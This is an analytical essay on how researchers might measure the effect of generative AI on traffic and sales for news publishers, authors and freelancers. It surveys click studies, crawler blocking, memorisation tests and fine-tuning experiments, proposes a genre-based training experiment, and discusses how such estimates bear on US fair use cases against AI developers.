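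The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches with an AI summary and 15 percent of those without one, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. This gap doesn't measure the effect of the summary, because Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types the name of a newspaper wants to visit it, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not click anything, with or without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses the same kind of browsing data, states that it can't support causal claims.

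Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by hiding Overviews from randomly chosen people. On searches where Google produced an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 among those who couldn't, a reduction of 38 percent. The number of searches did not change. Their later account on ProMarket puts the reduction at 39.8 percent. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that another randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a drop of about 40 percent.

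Agarwal and Sen's figures come close to a displacement rate. Each Overview reduced clicks to other websites by 0.61 − 0.38 = 0.23, or roughly one visit for every four Overviews shown. The net loss is a little smaller because some people follow the links inside the Overview. The participants were Americans using Chrome on a computer, so the rate on phones could differ.

The total loss also depends on how often Overviews appear. Liu cites Similarweb data showing them on 43 percent of American searches in mid-2026, up from 15 percent a year earlier. If each Overview prevented 0.23 clicks at both dates, the loss would have grown from about 3 to about 10 clicks per 100 searches.

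### How much of the fall in news traffic is due to AI?

Publishers' own traffic records show much larger falls. News sites' page views from Google Search fell by 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1 percent of publishers' page views.

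Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives a rough idea of how much of this decline Overviews could explain. Overviews appeared on about 42 percent of searches and reduced clicks on those searches by 38 percent. If all searches would otherwise have produced equally many clicks, Overviews would reduce total clicks by 0.42 × 0.38, or about 16 percent. That is less than half of Chartbeat's figure, and Google was already showing some Overviews in December 2024. The rest could come from people using chatbots instead of searching, changes in Google's ranking of news sites, or weaker interest in news. Overviews could also reduce clicks on news searches by more than the average.

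Individual cases are even harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, but that period begins seven months before ChatGPT's release.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, examined when visits to 30 newspaper sites declined. Before Google's AI Overviews arrived in May 2024, visits from search held steady and only direct visits declined, but afterwards both fell. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, so the dates alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

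### Learned answers and fetched pages

A chatbot can replace a visit to a website in two ways. It can answer from the patterns its model learned in training, as when someone asks how to sort a list in Python. Or it can fetch web pages when the user asks a question and summarise them, which is called retrieval. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrates retrieval with a user who asks when a museum opens today. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query, picks out relevant excerpts from the results and writes an answer from them.

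ChatGPT could not browse the web when it launched in November 2022, so the early Stack Overflow studies mostly measured the effect of answers the model had learned in training. The same is true of research by Padilla and colleagues, who found that households searched the web less after they started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023.

Most newer studies measure retrieval at least partly. AI Overviews summarise pages that Google finds for the search, so *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) classes them with retrieval systems rather than with chatbots that answer from memory. Studies of ChatGPT since late 2024 usually measure a mixture of the two, because ChatGPT answers some questions from memory and looks others up.

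Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tried to separate the two kinds of answer. They followed 45,386 American households and found that searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly after a household adopted ChatGPT. By weeks 20 to 30, searches had fallen by about 39 percent of their earlier average, which could reflect either kind of answer. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. Shi and colleagues compared these households with others that already used Google's Gemini chatbot. They found no detectable overall change in conventional searches, though households that had searched relatively little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of 36 percent. The rollout is a good natural experiment because users didn't choose its date, but the result concerns searches, and many searches never lead to a visit.

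A chatbot can fetch a newspaper's articles even if its developer never trained on them. If the chatbot would have summarised an article without that training, the lost visit counts towards the total effect but not the training effect.

Website owners can keep their pages out of training for Gemini models by blocking Google-Extended, but this doesn't keep the pages out of AI Overviews. Before September 2026, sites that had blocked Google-Extended and ranked in the top ten were still cited in 40 percent of the Overviews Liu examined, compared with 47 percent for sites that blocked no AI crawlers. A 38 percent loss of clicks to Overviews is therefore very weak evidence of what publishers would gain if Google stopped training on their work.

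The parties in the New York litigation also dispute this point. OpenAI argues that the publishers confuse training with browsing, which lets ChatGPT discuss current news, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers reply that both serve the same purpose as the original articles, which is to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors' summary of their brief, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). That shared purpose may matter legally, but it doesn't make the losses from training and browsing equal.

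The difference is especially large for *The New York Times* because of the articles' age. OpenAI says more than 95 percent of the *Times* articles in the case came out before November 2015 and two-thirds before 1981. Few people who ask about today's news would otherwise have read an article from 1975. Old articles may still have helped a model learn to write well, but traffic data can't show how much that contributes to the model's appeal.

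### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

A crawler is software that visits web pages and copies them. Website owners can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. About three-quarters of the newspaper sites in Zhao and Berman's study listed at least one AI crawler, mostly from mid-2023 on. Because the sites did this at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare those that had just listed a crawler with those that hadn't yet or never did.

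Visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks of blocking crawlers. An earlier draft reported 23 percent, according to PPC Land. Some of the missing visits could have been from the crawlers, so Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with browsing records from a panel of households. The estimate was similar, but the margin of error ran from a loss of about 14 percent to a gain of 2 percent. Over a longer period, the effect became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

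The explanation is also uncertain. Chatbots sent publishers few readers before May 2024, so losing links from chatbots can't account for a 7 percent fall. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned these publishers less often, which made people less likely to visit them directly. But that would have had to happen quickly, and blocking a training crawler doesn't remove articles from a model already trained on them. With only 30 newspapers in the main sample, a few unrelated drops could also have influenced the result.

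Blocking may affect a publisher's traffic differently depending on the crawler. Liu cites Lin (2026), who found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. A possible explanation is that retrieval sends some readers back to the sites and training sends none.

On 31 August 2026, Google began letting any website leave AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results, but hardly any did. Liu found that more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers were still cited a week later. By mid-November the share of sites without citations had not risen.

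Overviews may still reduce visits to publishers' sites. If one recipe site leaves, Google can answer the same question from a rival's page, and the site that left loses even the few clicks its link would have brought. Like record labels on Pandora, every site can be better off staying even if all of them would get more visits without Overviews. For the same reason, Zhao and Berman's 7 percent is at best an estimate of what a site loses by being absent from AI products that still exist, not of how many visits those products add or take away.

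### What chat logs and crawl counts can show

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced text from the publishers' articles word for word, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates. The publishers cite about 1,500 crawls for every reader sent to their sites, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* (Rijo, 2026). Neither figure measures the change in visits, which could be a large loss or a gain.

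Suppose 500,000 of the 20 million chats are about news. ChatGPT's crawlers copy 15 million pages, and 10,000 of the users follow a link to a newspaper. The table shows two scenarios that differ only in what these users would have done without ChatGPT.

| | Large loss | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copies in 20 million chats | 24 | 24 |
| Pages crawled per referral | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Visits through ChatGPT's links | 10,000 | 10,000 |
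| Visits the same users would have made without ChatGPT | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Net change in visits | −40,000 | +5,000 |
| Displacement rate per news chat | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The count of 24 copies measures only reproduction, but a good summary in new words can replace a visit just as well. The denominator also includes chats about recipes, homework and computer code, which would keep the rate low even if ChatGPT copied news articles fairly often when people asked about news.

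The publishers' experts also tried to force the models to reproduce articles. They used more than 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles. As with the test of Llama models on Books3, the result doesn't show what ordinary readers do.

The sample is in dispute. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of those the plaintiffs had requested, and removed so much text from the rest that the logs became unusable. If the missing chats or deleted text contained more news than what remains, the reported rate is too low, and a larger sample from the same logs would not correct it.

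The crawl ratio has the opposite problem, since it compares the pages a company copies with the visitors it sends but doesn't measure what readers do. A developer can copy a page once and use it in a million answers, or copy it a hundred times to check for updates and never use it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites data from the internet company Cloudflare showing that Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for each visitor it sent in mid-2025. Comparing 14 with 1,500 may help a publisher decide which crawlers to allow, but it doesn't measure how many visitors the publisher has lost.

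ChatGPT logs would be more useful if researchers could link them to the same users' browsing. They could then compare site visits after similar questions, depending on whether ChatGPT fetched a page. Ideally, OpenAI would decide at random whether it did. Researchers would also have to follow users long enough to see whether they cancelled subscriptions.

OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, came closer to measuring displacement by studying whether people visited the publishers' sites less after they adopted ChatGPT. He found no effect. The publishers' experts criticised his analysis, but OpenAI says they offered no estimate of their own. The result is less reassuring if its margin of error is wide. People also choose when to adopt ChatGPT. If they adopt it while becoming more curious about current events, their news reading might have risen without it, so a flat trend could hide a loss.

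OpenAI also points out that the *Times* has more subscribers and revenue than ever. A growing newspaper can still be losing readers to ChatGPT if it would otherwise have grown faster.

### Lost freelance commissions

A freelance writer can lose income to AI even if people keep reading her published work. If a company generates its product descriptions instead of hiring her, she loses the fee for a text she hasn't written yet, while her existing articles may earn as much as before. The Japanese visual creators described this kind of loss when they blamed AI for fewer orders from companies. Newsroom hiring doesn't measure it. Zhao and Berman found that editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' job advertisements, but a share can rise while the number of jobs falls, and job advertisements seldom cover one-off assignments. Researchers can estimate lost commissions with comparisons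 like the one between anime characters and wallpapers, but they should report them separately from lost sales, because a drop in commissions may leave demand for the training works unchanged.

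## Separate the effect of training from competition in general

A model trained without any in-copyright romances could still write romances that compete with them, so the sales those books lose to AI may not all come from training on them. Piracy researchers didn't have to make this distinction, because an illegal copy of an album can't exist without the album. None of the studies of books, images and news described so far compared models with different training data, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from training.

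Training on a novel reduces its author's sales only if the training changes the model, the change makes the model's output more attractive, and readers then buy that output instead of the novel. Most of the direct evidence is about how training changes the model.

### What a model retains from a book

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tested whether models know more about a book if it is in Books3, the collection of about 196,000 pirated books. They took about 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, hid one name in each passage and asked six models to supply it. In one passage from *The Lightning Thief*, a character pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the hidden name is Grover. People score about zero on similar tests, so a model that often gets the name right has probably seen the text.

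About half the books were in Books3. A simple comparison of the two halves could mislead, because popular books are more likely both to be pirated and to be quoted elsewhere. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, because Books3 contains unusually many books from certain years. Almost 14 percent of its titles come from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the estimated effect of being in Books3.

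| Model | Average score | Gain from Books3 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | none detected | – |

A gain of 23 percent sounds large, but it means about three more correct names in every 100.

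Publication year may also affect the scores in other ways. The sample runs to 2023, and a model can't have been trained on a book that came out after its training data ends. Another warning sign is that among books with more than 1,000 reviews, being in Books3 appeared to lower the scores, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. Training on a book is unlikely to lower a model's score on it. A more likely explanation is that many of the famous books outside the peak years are older, and people have had longer to quote them online.

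The comparison group also has a problem, because a book outside Books3 may still have been in a model's training data. Jia and Nagaraj got the text of their books from LibGen, a pirate library that AI developers have also used. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, the judge in the Anthropic case noted that the company had acquired at least five million books there. If models were trained on books in the comparison group, the table understates how much a model learns from a book. This could also be why Claude and Llama 70B had higher average scores than the GPT models but gained less from Books3.

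The gains were largest for books with few reviews. Jia and Nagaraj think this is because models can learn about popular books from summaries and reviews, so the full text adds less. This can be consistent with *Memorization* (2025), which reports that models reproduce more text from popular books, probably because copies of that text appear many times in the training data. A model may have learned a famous book very well and still lose almost nothing if the developer deletes one copy of it.

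Some models retain a great deal of their training text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that newer Llama models had memorized some books, including popular ones still in copyright, about ten times as thoroughly as the researchers' worst-case estimates. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extends the research to commercial products, but it covers only fourteen books and makes no claim about books in general.

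Memorization is good evidence that a developer trained on a text, but a model that remembers a character's name doesn't necessarily write better novels. Sag argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the name test shows "almost nothing" about the abilities that make a model useful, such as summarizing or drafting. He is right that the test is narrow, and Jia and Nagaraj state that they did not measure sales. Best-selling AI books share rare phrases with existing books, but these don't establish copying, because human-written bestsellers share many too.

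### Why comparing included and excluded books fails

Since the contents of Books3 are known, an economist could compare how sales changed for books inside and outside it, much as research on Google Books has done. But a model trained on some romances competes with all romances, so the comparison would miss any sales that both groups lose.

Suppose every romance would sell 1,000 copies if generative models didn't exist. A developer trains a model on half of the romances in print. Each romance would have lost 100 sales even if the model had been trained on none of them. Because training on romances makes the model better at writing them, each romance loses another 150 sales, whether or not it was in the training set. The books in the training set lose 2 more because the model can summarize their plots.

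The included books now sell 748 copies each and the excluded ones 750. The researcher finds a difference of 2 copies, although training cost the included books 152 sales each and the excluded ones 150. In general:

difference = (shared loss + extra loss of included books) − shared loss = extra loss of included books

The subtraction removes the shared loss, which is nearly all of the training effect in this example. The researcher would get the same answer of 2 whether the shared loss were zero or 500. If the model also recommended the books it was trained on, those books might outsell the excluded ones, and training would appear to help authors.

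A better instrument would make the estimate of the 2 copies more reliable, but the 150 would still cancel out. Jia and Nagaraj's instrument wouldn't work for sales anyway, because a book from 2013 and one from 2021 would have had different sales trends even if neither had been in Books3.

The comparison is still useful for measuring losses specific to a particular work. If people read a chatbot's summary of a business book instead of buying the book, books in the training data should lose more sales than similar books that were excluded. A near-zero difference would be evidence against that kind of loss, but not against competition from better AI-written books across the genre.

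### Opt-outs, licences and removals

To measure the shared loss, researchers need a change in the models' training data. Copyright owners sometimes cause such a change by opting out of training, signing a licence or getting works removed from a data set.

Most opt-outs cover too few works to isolate the effect of training. If one publisher blocks training crawlers, developers can still train on its competitors' books, so its own sales may hardly recover. The same objection applies to Lin's finding that news sites did not fall in traffic rankings when they blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Owners also choose when to opt out, and those already losing readers may be the most likely to do it.

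The Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, got Books3 taken off the web, but Jia and Nagaraj still found traces of it in the models they tested afterwards. We can therefore learn little about the effect of training by comparing sales before and after the takedown.

A licence often changes who gets paid without changing the model. Licences are more informative when they give a developer text it could not otherwise get. Jia and Nagaraj mention that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis licensed the contents of more than 3,000 journals for about $10 million. If some of those articles had been behind a paywall, a researcher could test whether people read the journals less after a model trained on them came out. But new models also improve in many other ways, and they would compete with journals that had signed no licence too.

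A court order could provide a much better test if it required every large developer to stop offering models trained on a whole category of works, such as in-copyright cookbooks, by a certain date. Researchers could then compare cookbook sales with sales of gardening books, which the order would not cover. The comparison would still miss part of the effect, because people could keep using models they had already downloaded.

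### Retraining without a group of works

Without waiting for a court order, developers could train two models that differ only in whether the disputed works are included. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) proposes a measure of this kind. Its "data compliance gap" is the difference in performance between a model trained on all available web pages and one trained without pages whose owners had opted out.

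Jia and Nagaraj describe a different ideal experiment, in which a developer would train a model on a random subset of comparable books and researchers would then test how well it knew each one. They note that this would be prohibitively expensive for models the size of commercial ones. It would also be the wrong experiment for measuring lost sales, because all of the books would compete with the same model and comparing their sales would again cancel out the loss they share. To measure that loss, researchers have to compare what readers buy when they can use a model trained on the books with what they buy when they can use one trained without them.

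Small models are cheaper to retrain, but experiments on them may be misleading. A book's inclusion in Books3 made no detectable difference to the smaller Llama model but a clear difference to the larger one. A study that used only small models could therefore conclude that training on books has little effect when it has a large effect on the models people use.

A drop in quality also has no fixed relationship to sales. Suppose readers give AI romances an average of 7 out of 10 if the model trained on in-copyright romances and 6 if it didn't. That one point could account for almost all of the sales lost to AI romances if most readers won't pay for anything below 6.5, but almost none if they would pay for a 5.

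### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning avoids most of the cost because the researcher starts with a finished model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, describes the main experiment of this kind.

Researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and had each copy write passages.

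The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage in some comparisons and the one closer to the author's style in others. The percentages below follow from the odds ratios in the paper.

| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted | Chose AI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
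| Expert readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning therefore reversed the experts' preference and strengthened the general readers' preference for AI writing. The odds ratios make these preferences look stronger than they were. After fine-tuning, the ratio for the experts' judgments of style was 8.16, but they chose the AI passage only about three times as often as the human one. The ratio is higher because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares that factor of about three.

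Pangram's detector identified 97 percent of the prompted passages as AI but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81 per author, compared with the $25,000 that the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. Generating the same number of words by prompting alone cost about $3, so most of the saving doesn't depend on training on the author's books.

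A follow-up from January 2026, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reports that experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 percent of pairs when the models were only prompted, and the AI passage in 62 percent after fine-tuning. These figures are further from 50 percent than those in the table partly because they are based on the majority verdict on each pair, which can enlarge a modest lead. The expert judgments appear to be the same data, since both papers report the same number of writers, number of pairs and level of agreement among experts, so the figures are not independent confirmation. The follow-up's 131 general readers chose the AI passage as better written in 56 percent of pairs before fine-tuning and 69 percent after.

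#### Was it the author's own books?

The experiment shows that fine-tuning helped, but not that the model needed that author's books. Much of the improvement in quality may have come from removing habits typical of AI writing. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link between how detectable a passage was as AI and how much experts disliked it, and afterwards they accounted for almost none. Fine-tuning on any good novelist might have removed the clichés just as well.

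To find out, the researchers would need another group of models, fine-tuned on similar authors or on out-of-copyright novels and asked to imitate the same 30 writers. If readers liked those passages equally well, fine-tuning on the author's own books would have contributed little. The difference would probably be larger for style than for general quality.

The two sets of AI passages also came from different models and covered different authors. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones write better without fine-tuning. The experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI may therefore be weaker now, and the benefit of fine-tuning may be smaller.

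### A preference is not a lost sale

The readers in these experiments compared an AI imitation of Atwood with a student's imitation of her. They never chose between AI and the original author because, as *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* explains, they could have found the original passage online or recognized it from the book. Someone who prefers the AI imitation to the student's may still want to read Atwood.

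They also had to pick one of the two passages, paid for neither and didn't know that a machine had written one. Both passages followed the same summary, so the test could not show whether the model could plot a novel or keep a reader interested for 300 pages.

The general readers also weren't necessarily the author's customers. They often praised passages for being easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for long sentences. Readers like this could prefer a model's imitation even if nobody who buys Wallace's books would.

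Suppose 70 out of 100 readers prefer the AI passage, and 20 of the 100 would have bought the author's next novel. If preferences are the same among those 20, then 14 of them prefer the AI passage. The author loses 14 sales if all 14 buy an AI novel instead, and none if they all buy the author's novel or both. If 2 switch, and 8 other people who would otherwise have bought nothing buy the AI novel, the displacement rate is 2 lost sales per 10 AI novels sold, or 0.2. The 70 percent preference is consistent with all of these outcomes.

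The experiment is still evidence about substitution, because readers liked the fine-tuned passages. If they had hated them, it would be hard to believe that such writing could take many sales from good novelists. Any loss of sales now depends on price, labelling and readers' loyalty to authors, none of which the researchers varied.

### Why fine-tuning differs from general training

Authors mostly complain that developers included their books in a general training set. Jia and Nagaraj note that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A novel of about 100,000 tokens would be one part in 150 million. When researchers fine-tune a model on one author's books, those books make up all of the additional training data, so the effect on her sales could be much larger.

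GPT-4o had probably already been trained on many of the authors' books before anyone fine-tuned it. The experiment therefore measures what another, concentrated round of training adds, and leaves out the effect of whatever the model had already learned from those books.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce passages from books by more than 30 other authors. Murakami's novels don't contain those passages, so the models must have retained them from earlier training. A fine-tuned model's writing can therefore depend on many books besides those used for fine-tuning. Crediting all of its appeal to the author it was fine-tuned on would exaggerate that author's contribution.

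These experiments are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on one author to sell imitations. For a general-purpose chatbot, researchers need to vary a much larger group of works.

### A study that varies training data by genre

Genres are a practical choice because novels in the same genre compete for the same readers, and a model can learn the same conventions from them. Ginsburg and Dhillon divide self-published fiction into eight groups, but four of them are types of romance. A model trained without sports romances could learn most of what it needed to write them from the other three types. It would be better to merge the four, which leaves five genres: romance, fantasy and horror, crime, science fiction, and general fiction.

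A developer would train a base model on text that excludes in-copyright novels. It could not start from an existing commercial model because that model may already have learned from such novels. It would then continue training seven versions of the base model. One would train on in-copyright novels from all five genres, five would each leave out a different genre, and one would train on no in-copyright novels. To keep the amount of training equal, the developer would replace the missing novels with licensed or out-of-copyright prose. Two models trained on the same text can still differ by chance, so the developer should train each version at least twice.

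Each version would generate several dozen novels in every genre, using the same outlines and the same automated editing. Researchers would then recruit regular buyers of genre fiction and give each $15 to spend in an online test shop for their favourite genre. The shop would sell human-written and AI novels at ordinary prices, and people could keep any money they didn't spend. Half the readers would see labels on the AI novels.

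The outcome is the number of human-written novels people buy. Suppose the results per 100 readers, averaged across the genres, are:

| AI novels in the shop | Human-written novels bought |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| From the version with no in-copyright novels | 56 |
| From the version missing only this genre | 54 |
| From the version trained on all five genres | 50 |

The total effect is 10 lost sales. Training on in-copyright novels of the same genre accounts for 54 − 50, or 4. Training on in-copyright novels of every genre accounts for 56 − 50, or 6, because some of what a model learns from crime novels also helps it write romances. The remaining 10 − 6, or 4, would have been lost even if the model had not been trained on any in-copyright novels.

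The study would need about 2,500 readers for each row of the table, or 10,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 4 purchases per 100 readers. Their spending money would total $150,000, probably much less than the cost of training the models. Researchers should use the largest models they can afford and repeat part of the study with smaller ones to see whether the training effect grows with model size.

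The main threat is that the missing novels' content still gets into the training data, because fans post long extracts and reviewers describe plots in detail. Liu and colleagues searched a large collection of web text for the book passages their models had reproduced and found about 39 percent of them. If the version trained "without romances" was trained on thousands of romance extracts, the study will underestimate the training effect. Jia and Nagaraj's name test can check for this. A model that was not exposed to the missing novels should do no better on them than on similar novels published after its training data ends.

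A test shop also fixes the number of AI novels on sale. In the real market, a model that writes better romances may encourage people to publish more of them, which would add to the loss. Researchers could vary the number of AI novels in the shop to see how much it affects the loss.

The developer could then check the experiment's results against actual sales. The publisher's data that Ginsburg and Dhillon used cover about 500,000 e-books, which make up roughly 95 percent of daily e-book sales on Amazon. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* describes another source, Reimers and Waldfogel's records of 479,000 books in eight Amazon subcategories from 2008 to 2025. If the experiment reflects the real market, human-written books should have lost more sales in the genres where training made the most difference. Five genres are too few to rule out coincidence, so the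 developer would need to repeat the experiment with narrower groups, such as Regency romances or police procedurals, and remove closely related books along with each group.

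## Use an estimate as evidence in a copyright case

In a fair use case, the reason for a loss matters as much as its size, because copyright gives authors rights over what they wrote but no right to keep their readers. Even if an economist proved that AI had reduced an author's sales by a tenth, a court could still decide that the loss didn't count.

### The four factors

Copying a whole book without permission normally infringes its copyright, but a developer isn't liable if the copying was fair use. American judges weigh four factors:

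1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the work, such as whether it is creative or factual.
3. How much of the work the defendant used.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The first and fourth fair use factors often decide the case. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or adds something new. Fenwick reports that the judges in the Meta and Anthropic book cases both found training highly transformative. Authors will therefore probably need a strong case on the fourth factor, market harm, to defeat a fair use defence.

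### Which losses count

In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled on Google's scanning of books still in copyright, which let people search the books and read short snippets. The judges accepted that authors would lose some sales because of the snippets, but ruled for Google because a loss has to be "meaningful or significant", a requirement OpenAI stresses in its own defence. They also considered why a sale was lost, because a reader who finds a date in a snippet may no longer need the book, and copyright doesn't protect historical facts.

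The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in 1994, when it said that a parody can destroy demand for a song, as a scathing review can for a play, without causing any harm that copyright law recognises. An expert therefore has to provide both a displacement rate and an account of what readers found in the substitute.

Judges can also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. This question is close to the counterfactual in which every developer leaves the disputed works out of its training data. When judges consider it, evidence about one company's model is less useful, including Meta's data on sales after it launched Llama.

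The potential market includes adaptations and sequels as well as the book itself. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling on software, judges can also weigh the public benefits of the copying, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate that AI books made readers better off could therefore be evidence for a developer.

### Who has to prove harm

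Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on the Second Circuit's 2024 ruling against the Internet Archive, which had lent out scanned books online. The court held that the defendant must show its use doesn't compete in the relevant markets. Copyright owners don't have to supply numbers, because judges may draw logical inferences about harm.

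In practice, authors who offer no evidence take a large risk. The authors suing Meta did so and lost.

The burden of proof also affects how a judge should read an uncertain estimate. Suppose an expert finds that AI reduced sales of the plaintiffs' books by 6 percent, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about 14 percent to a gain of about 2 percent, so the developer can truthfully report no statistically significant effect. But judges and juries in civil cases generally decide what is more likely than not. If a judge considers a 5 percent loss meaningful and has no other evidence, the estimate implies about a 60 percent chance that the loss was at least that large. To prove that there was no meaningful harm, the developer would need an estimate precise enough to make a loss of that size unlikely.

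### What the first rulings asked of the evidence

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta but suggested how other authors might win. He reasoned that when someone buys a romance written by a model instead of one written by a person, the model's book has replaced the person's, even if the model copied nothing. The plaintiffs had barely raised this argument, known as market dilution, and had no evidence for it. His remarks on it were therefore dicta, meaning they didn't decide the case.

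Chhabria described the harm as the result of training on copyrighted books. Evidence of the total effect wouldn't be enough to show that training caused the harm, so authors following his suggestion need an estimate of the training effect, or at least good reasons to think it is large.

In the same month, the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic rejected the dilution argument altogether. In his *Order on Fair Use*, he assumed for the sake of argument that training would produce an explosion of competing works, but he compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Because he had already assumed this effect, even a perfect estimate of it could not have changed his mind.

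Thomson Reuters v. Ross produced the first federal appeals ruling on AI training. Madigan (2026) reports in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the Third Circuit upheld the judgment for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026 and rejected Ross's fair use defence. The judges called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" and found market harm, according to the R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026). The trial court had found that Ross copied 2,243 headnotes.

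Ross's search engine wasn't a generative model, and it competed directly with Westlaw. In a case like that, an economist knows who the customers are and can check whether they switched. But most chatbot users never intended to buy the plaintiff's novel. The ruling weakens any claim that training is always fair use, and Madigan's headline suggests that generative AI companies should worry about it. But the ruling doesn't settle whether non-infringing novels can count as market harm, and it doesn't bind judges in New York or California, where the main generative AI cases are pending.

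### A split within the federal government

The US Copyright Office endorsed the market dilution theory in May 2025, a month before Chhabria did. Its report is advisory, so judges don't have to follow it.

On 1 September 2026, the Department of Justice asked the court hearing the OpenAI cases to ignore the Copyright Office's report, saying its reasoning was "threadbare" and deserved no deference. The Department also noted that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, was contesting her removal.

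The Department argues that training and output are separate uses. It says the training copy can't replace a book because training shows nothing to the public, and outputs can cause a recognised harm only if they substantially resemble the original. If the court agrees, only losses from reproduction or close imitation of protected text will matter, so estimates of the total effect or the training effect won't be relevant.

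But a training copy can affect a market only through the model's later output. If judges never count output when they assess training, they could almost never find that training caused market harm under the fourth factor. The Department would reply that a copyright owner can still sue over an output that copies protected text.

### The OpenAI litigation

In April 2025 the federal courts sent a dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft to Sidney Stein, a judge in Manhattan. In September 2026 both sides asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a judge can grant only if the important facts aren't in dispute. On 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are written by outsiders who want to influence the decision (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026)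 reports that 29 of the briefs support the copyright owners, 19 support the companies and 8 support neither, and that at least 44 discuss dilution. Stein had not ruled by early December.

Gregory Leonard, OpenAI's economist in the book cases, found no systematic fall in the plaintiffs' sales trend after OpenAI launched its products, and no statistically significant effect on prices. He also compared more than 100 of the plaintiffs' 194 books with books that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no statistically significant difference in sales trends.

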